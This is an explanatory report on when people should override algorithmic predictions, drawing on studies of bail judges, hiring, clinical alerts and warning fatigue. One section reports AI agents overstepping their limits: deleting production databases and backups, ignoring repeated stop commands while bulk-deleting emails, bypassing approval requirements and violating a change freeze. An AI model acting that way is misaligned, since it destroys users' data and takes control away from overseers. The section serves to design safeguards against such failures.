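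Each participant who had AI help reported two illegal posts, one with correct help and one with an error. When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people who saw both sides chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion. When it was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both sides also took longer, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204. Taken at face value, these accuracy figures imply that showing both sides would lead to more correct choices overall if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time.

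Seeing both sides helped most with near misses, in which the AI favoured a plausible but incorrect provision, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. It multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 11 in these cases. The estimates imply a factor of about four when the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, and no benefit when it favoured an irrelevant one, which people could more easily reject without help. A one-sided explanation is most likely to mislead people in near misses, because a good case can be made for the wrong answer.

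Some of the improvement might come from removing the highlight rather than from changing the arguments, because the single suggestion was already highlighted and the evaluative display had no preselected answer. The evaluative display still favored the wrong provision, because the researchers gave that provision stronger arguments than its competitors. People overcame this bias more often than they overcame a direct recommendation.

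Participants made better choices, but independent raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the explanations they wrote for their reports. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, people who had seen both sides were no less likely to ask for severe action against the post.

### Flags on unusual cases

A signal can also be about the case instead of the answer. A model may be less reliable on cases unlike those it learned from, and software can sometimes detect such cases before anyone knows whether the answer is right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this in the last of its four experiments, which together involved 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom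 and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions.

The formula made one kind of error easy to foresee. It ignored the balance between bedrooms and bathrooms, so it greatly overpriced a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers used the formula to design such cases. But in the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected this overpricing less than those who could not, although they were better at predicting the model's prices when it used only two features.

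Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw its formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the distraction idea more directly. Half of them saw a message in red beside two strange apartments, with a note about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and a request to take it into account.

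People who saw the message moved significantly further from the model's inflated prices. With the message, people who saw the formula also no longer did significantly worse than those who did not. The message named a feature that people could see and understand, without giving an error rate or a better price. Most people know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment.

The researchers had invented both flagged apartments, so neither had a true selling price. They judged participants' estimates better because the model's prices were clearly too high. They also flagged only cases where they knew the model would fail. A real detector would flag some unusual apartments that the model had priced correctly, and people might then replace good estimates with worse ones. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by following the model than by adjusting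 its predictions.

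## What should an override rule say?

An override rule states a condition and the action to take when it holds. The message beside the strange apartments was only a request to take an unusual mix of rooms into account, so people had to decide for themselves what to do about it. A complete rule also specifies who may act and by when, what they record, and when the rule expires.

### Turning a caution into a rule

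Suppose a hospital's guidance on the readmission classifier reads: "Use clinical judgement where the prediction may not reflect the patient's circumstances." Every patient has circumstances missing from the classifier's data, so a doctor could cite this guidance to justify overriding every prediction or none.

To turn the warning into a rule, the hospital has to replace "circumstances" with something a doctor can find out before the patient leaves. The electronic record omits whether patients take their prescribed medicines, so the rule could apply when the patient, a relative or the pharmacy reports that the patient has stopped taking them. Stopping should make a return to hospital more likely, which casts doubt on "low risk" predictions but not on "high risk" ones. The rule should therefore apply only when the classifier predicts "low risk".

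The choice of action depends on how often each option would have been wrong. Suppose that 30 of the last 100 such patients rated low-risk came back within 30 days, and that the discharge nurse, who assessed the same patients, was wrong about 15. Reversing the rating would have been wrong 70 times, so the doctor should pass the case to the nurse. If the nurse needs 20 minutes and a wrong decision is as bad as losing ten hours of staff time, passing the case on is worthwhile when the classifier is wrong more than 18.3% of the time (the nurse's 15%, plus 20 minutes divided by ten hours). The observed error rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the true rate is probably above that threshold.

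The rule should specify who can act and by when. If the doctor needs a consultant's approval and the consultant is in surgery, the patient may go home before the nurse is called. Letting any doctor on the ward call the nurse is simpler, as long as they call before signing the discharge papers. The rule also needs a fallback for days when no nurse is free.

The record should include cases where the condition held and nobody called the nurse, so that the hospital can compare them with the cases where someone did. This comparison can mislead, since a patient whom the nurse sends to the outpatient programme may stay well because of it, and the override will then look like a mistake.

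Finally, the rule should lapse when the developer updates the classifier or adds pharmacy data to its inputs. The finished version might read:

> If a patient rated low-risk has stopped taking prescribed medicines, set the rating aside and ask the discharge nurse for an assessment before signing the discharge papers. Any doctor on the ward may do this. If no nurse is free in time, keep the rating and book a phone call for the next day. Record the rating, the nurse's answer and any return within 30 days. This rule applies to version 3 of the classifier and ends on 30 June 2027.

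Naming an action can change decisions even if it tells people nothing new about the risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes an example from Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations based on an algorithm's risk predictions in some cases but not others. Albright studied the difference and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that judges face less serious consequences for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. An instruction to override might protect doctors in the same way, though the Kentucky recommendations came from the algorithm itself.

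### Broken legs

No hospital can list every fact that might justify an override. In a classic example from 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would override the formula. Researchers still call such cases "broken legs". The fact is certain and decisive, but the formula doesn't include it. It may also be too rare to be built into a formula from past data.

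A rule that forbade all unlisted overrides would therefore produce some absurd decisions. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed research on clinical prediction in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding less often, but said that nobody had studied this adequately.

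Even a perceptive person can add errors by overriding a good formula, because its right answers far outnumber its wrong ones. Someone who reverses 70 of a formula's 100 wrong answers but also 90 of its 900 right ones raises the number of errors from 100 to 120.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, separates two kinds of information that a judge has and a risk algorithm lacks. Some can bear on the outcome, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and the rest is noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. A judge who feels that a defendant is an exception may not know which kind prompted the feeling. The review found that judges often override risk tools and that there is little evidence about when this helps.

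### What people do with discretion

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a large set of discretionary overrides at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. Half of all workers in these jobs left within about 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after testing began stayed about 25% longer.

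The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose job tenures were 6–7% shorter.

Some of these exceptions may not have been real, because the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. But the results held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened. Hoffman and colleagues also tested individual exceptions by comparing the applicants hired first with those passed over and hired in a later month. Greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them,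 and yellows stayed roughly 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too noisy to be conclusive. In the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were giving up long service for faster workers.

The study does not show that every firm should make its managers follow a test. The workers did one simple task, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards. A manager's impression of an applicant may be more useful when the job is complex. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that taking away managers' discretion could demoralise them.

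In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased profits on growth-stage products and lost money on mature and declining ones. Past sales are probably a poor guide to demand for a product that is still catching on, and merchants may hear about that demand before it shows up in the data.

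A retailer could easily turn this into a rule that merchants may override the tool for growth-stage products and must otherwise follow it. Merchants can see a product's stage before they decide, although somebody has to define where growth ends. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found a similar pattern among salespeople. A model of their pricing usually earned more than they did, but human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. In all these cases the model probably has little relevant history, so "few past cases like this one" may be a good starting point for finding override conditions.

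### The judges whose overrides helped

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem using data on 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers extrapolated from those judges to estimate how often all the defendants below that score would have missed court or been arrested again.

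They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will have more released defendants who reoffend, even if the judge ranks defendants well by risk. In this comparison, a judge who departed from the algorithm only by being more lenient or stricter would match the algorithm's misconduct rate.

Judges overrode 18% of recommendations, rejecting 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

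The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges and treated the information it used in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

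Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found that estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify who was good at overriding. A court would do better to base its rule on the reasons for an override than on which judge makes it. The researchers suggest teaching judges to consider the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail. A rule could name those facts and exclude the defendant's address. The evidence for which facts matter is only suggestive, so a court should test such a list before relying on it.

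Putting judges under pressure does not seem to be a substitute. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct rates changed little. A record of overrides is useful if somebody compares the reasons with the outcomes, but public attention may only make people more cautious.

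These studies are good evidence against unlimited discretion but weaker evidence for written override rules, because none of them compared people who had such a rule with people who used their own judgement. The merchants' results come closest to that comparison, since they show where a simple rule would have kept the good overrides and prevented the bad ones. But a rule chosen after seeing the results needs another trial on new products.

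### Telling people what the model uses

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people override badly even when they know something useful because they average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm about the same weight every time. The right weight depends on why the two predictions differ.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units and a shop manager expects 140. If the manager knows about a promotion that isn't in the algorithm's data, the better forecast may be close to 140. If the manager has no extra information, the better forecast is probably close to 100. A manager who always gives their own forecast a weight of 30% will predict 112 in both cases, which is about 28 too low with the promotion and 12 too high without it. The manager relies on the algorithm too much in the first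 case and too little in the second, so general advice to trust it more or less can't fix both errors.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended to behave as the researchers had expected, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, the researchers tried to get people to stop averaging altogether and depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34%.

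A list of the model's inputs makes a usable override condition because a person can check it without knowing the right answer or understanding the model. For example, a manager has a reason to adjust a forecast for a promotion that isn't on the list. If the promotion is listed, the forecast already reflects it to some extent, and adjusting for it would count it twice.

If a rule tells people to override the model because a fact is missing from its list of inputs, it also needs evidence that the fact affects the outcome, and ideally by how much. The bail algorithm did not use race or place of residence, and judges who gave such facts a lot of weight tended to do worse. A list of inputs also doesn't show whether the model handles those inputs badly. The apartment-price model used the number of bathrooms, and its error came from how it counted them.

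For numerical predictions, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The shop manager would answer "add 40 for the promotion". The paper proves, in simplified models, that this makes predictions more accurate when human judgement contains random error. This makes sense because a person who forecasts from scratch has to estimate everything again, including what the algorithm already estimates well.

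### Letting the system apply the rule

Software can also check the condition, as it did for IntegrAI's on-screen recommendations. It can go further and withhold the model's answer, so that there is nothing to override. Researchers call it abstention when a model gives no answer because its answer would likely be wrong. In a more selective version, the decision to withhold also depends on whether the person needs help.

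Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested the selective version after noticing a problem in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, people estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release, then saw an algorithm's estimate. The person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and seeing the advice made the final estimate worse in about a third of those.

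To solve this, the researchers trained a second model to decide when to show people the algorithm's estimate. The training data were 6,250 predictions that people had made unaided. The model used the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own first estimate to predict which estimate would be closer to the truth. The researchers then asked 1,096 people to assess 50 defendants each. The second model showed the algorithm's estimate for 37% of predictions, and its decision whether to show it was right 74% of the time.

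The table compares it with four alternatives. The score is one minus the mean squared error, so higher is better. A false alarm is a predicted violation by someone who kept to the terms.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| On a random subset of cases | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
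| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it really was better | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Selective advice beat constant advice by a small margin on this score. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so most of these people would still have done better to copy it. The method in the last row can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. But people outperformed the algorithm with it, which shows how much they could gain from better timing.

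People seem to take advice more seriously when they see it less often. They accepted 31% of the algorithm's estimates when they saw all of them, 68% when they saw a random subset and 74% with the selective system. But they made worse predictions with the random subset than with constant advice, so giving less advice helps only if the system gives it at the right moments.

The selective system also changed which mistakes people made. Compared with constant advice, it cut false alarms by 15 percentage points but increased missed violations by almost ten. If 30% of defendants break their terms, as in the data behind the algorithm, that means about 11 fewer false alarms and three more missed violations per 100 defendants. A court that considers a missed violation more than about four times as bad as a false alarm should prefer constant advice. A designer therefore has to decide how bad each kind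 of mistake is before training such a system, just as someone writing a rule does.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a different way of dividing fact-checking between people and AI. The best policy they found let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People tended to give the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy.

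This policy removes the override where people would be most likely to misuse it, but it also leaves nobody to notice a broken leg in those cases. Software can apply a condition only if the relevant fact is in its data, so the doctor still has to report that the patient has stopped taking the medicines. A hospital could automate the confident predictions and still let staff reopen a case for a short list of such facts.

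### When an agent has already acted

All the rules so far assume that the AI gives its answer and waits. But an AI agent may carry out dozens of steps before anyone looks. An override then works only if someone can notice the problem, decide to intervene and get the command through before the agent does the damage.

This time sometimes runs out in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents. In 60 of them, people could see that something was wrong but had no real chance to stop it. The agent was working largely on its own in 54 of those 60, although such agents account for only 242 of the 695 incidents. These counts don't measure how common each failure is among all agents in use, since public databases tend to collect dramatic cases.

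In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for any warning, however specific, to help someone who was watching. In another, an alignment director at Meta saw an agent start to delete emails in bulk and repeatedly told it to stop, without effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, more than 200 emails were gone. She had recognised the error and chosen the right action, but she could not carry it out from her phone.

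An agent can be made to ask for approval before each action, but Wang and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. The agent may skip the approval step, or the designers may have left it out for the one operation that matters. People who approve everything may stop reading the requests. Amazon's cloud division normally required two people to approve production changes. A coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed this requirement, then took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

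A prohibition in the agent's instructions is weaker still. Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database during an explicit freeze on changes. An override rule for an agent therefore has to be part of its permissions. For example, the agent's account could be blocked from deleting data that has no separate backup until an engineer who didn't assign the task approves. If nobody replies, the deletion does not happen. The condition is the type of action, which software can recognise before the action takes effect. An agent that takes 500 steps might trigger it only five times, so the engineer has a reasonable chance of reading each request.

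Designers can also give people more time to step in. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, people have that long to catch a mistake that would otherwise have been final in nine seconds. This only works for actions that can be undone. In one incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

### What EU law requires

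The EU's AI Act gives people a broad right to override high-risk systems, and Articles 13 and 14 set out what they must have to use that right. As of December 2026, neither article applies. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act postponed this to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and criminal justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

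Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to provide instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also cover the data the system needs as input, how to interpret its output, and the measures for human oversight. The Wisconsin court's cautions would not have been enough, because they gave no accuracy figures.

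Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to reject its output in any particular situation and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For an agent, the power to interrupt could be more useful than the right to disregard an answer. But a stop button would not have saved the database that disappeared in nine seconds, so the safe state has to include limits on what the agent can do before anyone presses the button.

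These provisions would supply several parts of an override rule. A supplier that knows its classifier is less accurate for patients who do not take their medicines would have to disclose this, and the description of the input data could help a doctor see what the classifier leaves out. But the articles do not require the supplier to give an error rate for every such circumstance, or to say at what rate a doctor should stop using the prediction. The instructions also go to the hospital, which might not pass the relevant part on to the ward in a form a doctor can use.

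The supplier could not write the whole rule, because it cannot know how often this hospital's discharge nurse is wrong, how long an assessment takes or who is on duty at four in the afternoon. Unless the hospital works these things out, its doctors will have to guess when to use their right to override any prediction, much as the bail judges did.

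## Why do people ignore warnings they could act on?

A doctor may understand an override rule, have time to follow it and still ignore it. One common reason is that most earlier warnings were false alarms. Suppose software that checks a model's answers flags 80% of the wrong ones but also 10% of the right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong 20% of the time and 1,000 from an improved model that is wrong 2% of the time.

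| | Model wrong 20% of the time | Model wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Error rate among flagged answers | 67% | 14% |
| Error rate among other answers | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The software detects errors equally well in both cases. But the better model makes fewer errors and produces more right answers that the software can flag by mistake, so about six in seven flags are false alarms.

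Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the positive predictive value. It depends on the model's overall error rate p (the base rate), the share of errors the software catches, H, and the share of right answers it flags, F:

predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

To catch 80% of the better model's errors and keep the predictive value (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) at 67%, the software could flag only about 0.8% of the right answers instead of 10%. Its ability to tell wrong answers from right ones (d′) would have to rise from 2.1 to 3.2, which may be especially difficult if the remaining errors are subtle.

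Whether a person should heed a flag depends on the override threshold. A doctor who gets 20% of cases wrong when working alone should override the weaker model's flagged answers but not the better model's. The better model made 16 errors in its 114 flagged answers, and a doctor who overrode all of them would make about 23. Checking those answers could still be worthwhile, since the 30-minute check in the hospital example is worth doing at any error rate above 5%.

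With the better model, however, the doctor needs about seven checks to find one error, compared with one and a half for the weaker model. The first six checks have a 40% chance of finding nothing. A doctor could easily conclude that the flags are useless, even though checking them saves time in the long run.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have long experience with this problem. Prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies, doses and drugs that interact badly. In research on these alerts, "override" means dismissing the alert and going ahead with the prescription, so a doctor who overrides an alert is ignoring a warning.

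*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average dismissal rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated an average dismissal rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts, with a margin of error of about seven points. The rate was lower in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), where users dismissed 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease.

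Many of these dismissals were reasonable. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the dismissals appropriate. The type of alert accounts for some of this variation. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors dismissed allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy dismissals appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

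Reviewers also vary in how often they judge it appropriate to dismiss the same type of alert. In two intensive-care studies that began in 2016, doctors dismissed around nine in ten drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 82% of these dismissals appropriate in one study and none in the other. The patients, the alerts and the reviewers' standards may all have differed between the studies. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with inappropriate dismissals ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

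Some alerts have an even lower predictive value than the flags on the better model. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined the medical records behind 382 alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The alerts were for 20 drugs chosen because doctors often dismissed their alerts, so the figure doesn't represent the whole system. For these drugs, though, a doctor who assumed every alert was irrelevant would have been right 93% of the time.

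Doctors may also know something the alert doesn't take into account. A common reason for dismissing an alert is that the patient has tolerated the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process them. Doctors accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts, but only 40% of those for patients who had taken such painkillers before. The figures imply that they accepted 96% of the rest. Past use without trouble is relevant, although it doesn't rule out harm later.

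### Do fewer alerts get more attention?

Reducing the number of alerts can help. At one health system, an alert about COVID precautions appeared about 8,200 times a week. Staff replaced it with less intrusive prompts and cut the number of alerts to about 1,450. Over the same period, the share of admitted patients with symptoms for whom staff ordered precautions rose from 23% to 61%. Because the prompts changed along with the number of alerts, better design may have contributed as much to the improvement as fewer interruptions did.

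Making alerts more specific isn't always the right response to a high dismissal rate. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts because there are too many or because most are irrelevant. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one explained how to tell whether doctors had alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

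Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue would lead doctors to dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. If doctors wrongly dismiss one type much more than others, they may be underestimating the danger it warns about. The hospital should then make the severity of that danger clearer rather than narrow the alert, which could leave dangerous prescriptions without a warning. The researchers recommend measuring fatigue by a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

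By a rough version of that test, the painkiller alerts did not lose their effect over time. Doctors accepted 60% to 66% of them each year from 2020 to 2024. Each alert concerned a particular patient's genes, and this specificity may have helped, but the study did not compare them with less specific alerts.

A large fall in dismissals would not prove that patients were safer. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of drug-interaction software on patient outcomes as unproven.

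### Knowing a limit and expecting it

People can also fail to act on a true warning when they have had no false alarms. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with Volvo employees on a test track. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance from a car in front. Sixteen had read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to intervene. The other 60 had about half an hour of training, which explained that the car would not detect objects in the road and that drivers had to brake or steer around them.

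After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The self-steering car did not brake, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were all looking at it.

Dashboard reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but neither that nor holding the steering wheel was enough to prevent crashes. Of the 30 trained drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel, nine crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to.

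*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reports that 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object, despite having learned otherwise before the drive. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. The researchers asked about trust after the event, so some drivers may have cited it to explain a slow reaction. But the video recordings also show that drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, and some never touched the wheel.

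Forgetting probably doesn't explain most of the crashes. Five of the 16 drivers who read the manual shortly before driving crashed (31%), as did 16 of the 60 who had received the training (27%), in most cases between a day and two weeks earlier. A driver could remember that the car did not detect objects in the road and still not expect it to hit the one ahead. Half an hour of smooth driving made the limit seem unlikely to matter, but the car had not met an obstacle in that time, so the drive was no evidence of how it would handle one.

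The 16 drivers who read the manual had also seen the car make a mistake. Halfway through the drive, it drifted into the next lane, and six of them did not steer it back. The car eventually corrected itself, which may have led them to expect it to handle later problems too.

Most drivers in these experiments avoided the object, and no uninstructed group faced the same situation without automatic braking, so the instructions may have helped. The setting was also artificial. Test leaders were in the car, the obstacles were harmless, and a few drivers said they had recognised that a crash would probably not be dangerous. However, more recent evidence supports the concern about slow reactions. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers responded to hazards significantly later when supervising an automated car than when driving themselves.

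A person reading AI answers can have the same problem as the trained workers who did not follow their own guidelines, even with more time to think. A doctor who has accepted 40 good predictions in a row may know that the classifier ignores whether patients take their medicines, but not think of it when the next patient mentions stopping theirs.

### The effort of complying

People who believe and remember a warning may still decide that acting on it is too much trouble. *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016) combined 66 papers on product warning labels, with 33,243 participants in total. The analysis separates labels about using a product safely, such as instructions to wear gloves when handling a chemical, from labels that urge people to consume less or stop, such as those on cigarettes and alcohol.

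The two kinds of label had almost the same effect on people's judgements of the product (correlations of 0.21 and 0.22), but safe-use labels had a much larger effect on behaviour (0.39) than the others (0.18). If half of all people behave safely, a correlation of 0.39 is roughly equivalent to 70% behaving safely with a label and 30% without one, while 0.18 is equivalent to 59% and 41%.

Purmehdi's explanation is that cutting down or quitting takes more effort than using a product carefully. This is plausible, but the analysis could not test it directly because too few studies had measured the effort of complying. Smokers may also continue because they are addicted. The analysis also counted some statements of intention as behaviour, and intentions are easier to change than actions. More direct evidence comes from a laboratory chemistry task with a warning to put on a mask and gloves. People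 complied less often when this took more effort, and another person's behaviour could also raise or lower compliance.

People do heed some web browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) covered more than 25 million warnings that appeared during ordinary use of Firefox and Chrome. People ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. For Chrome, that figure was 70.2%, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013).

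Akhawe and Felt suggest that Chrome users were either disregarding valid warnings or seeing too many invalid ones. Ignoring a connection warning may be the quickest way to reach a site someone uses every day and has good reason to trust. The data include what people clicked but not whether each site was dangerous, so it is unclear how many of those decisions were mistakes.

### Does repetition make people stop noticing?

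People can get used to a warning and stop responding to it, which psychologists call habituation. Repeated false alarms could plausibly cause this. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that dismissing false alarms can become automatic, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter. In a hospital study described by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift dismissed more of them and reported being less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the nurses with more alerts may also have had less time for each one, so habituation may not explain the difference.

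The evidence from product labels is less worrying. Purmehdi found that labels tended to work slightly better when people encountered them more often (a correlation of 0.12). However, few studies had tested very frequent exposure, where habituation is most likely. It is therefore unclear whether a correct warning loses its effect through repetition alone, or mainly when people learn that they can safely ignore it.

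### Why a warning should include an action

Disaster researchers advise officials to tell people what to do as well as what the danger is, because the right response isn't always obvious. People may need to leave at once if there is a wildfire, but they may be safest indoors with the windows closed if there is a toxic cloud. People who receive an alarming message also tend to look for confirmation and ask what others are doing before they act, and clear instructions can shorten this delay.

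An instruction is useful only to someone who can follow it, so telling people to evacuate does not help those without transport. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes hospital alerts that failed in this way. One prompted clinicians to review patients' home medicines on admission, but it also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another, about suicide risk, gave nurses no action to take within the alert. Similarly, some users who dismissed the blood-pressure alerts wrote that the decision belonged to another doctor.

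### Matching the remedy to the cause

A hospital that finds doctors ignoring its override rule needs to know why before it changes the rule. A record of what the doctors did and found may help identify the cause, since dismissal rates alone won't reveal it.

| Cause | Likely sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The warning is usually wrong | Checks rarely find an error | Narrow the condition or make the warning less intrusive |
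| The action takes too much effort | People comply more when they have time | Make the action quicker or make it the default |
| The reader cannot do the task | People pass the case on or leave it unresolved | Send the warning to someone who can act, or supply an alternative |
| The reader forgets or does not expect the problem | People can explain the rule but miss cases that fit it | Prompt them at the moment of decision or let software apply the rule |

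If a warning is usually wrong, making it more forceful mostly wastes people's time. A hospital can instead interrupt people only for the most serious or most certain cases. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that divided alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%.

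Those figures don't show that stronger alerts are better, because each level covered different problems and the mandatory level gave doctors less choice. The study recommends keeping mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient definitely should not receive. A hospital should also consider whether stopping 517 prescriptions justifies 52,146 reminders, which depends on how much harm those prescriptions would have caused.

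The best field evidence for reducing effort comes from a later redesign of Chrome's warning about insecure connections. The designers used visual cues to promote the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points. They had much less success making the warning easier to understand. Design can therefore change what people do without helping them understand the warning, which is dangerous if the recommended action is wrong. A hospital that made "call the nurse" the default for every flagged patient would overwhelm the nurse if most of the flags were false.

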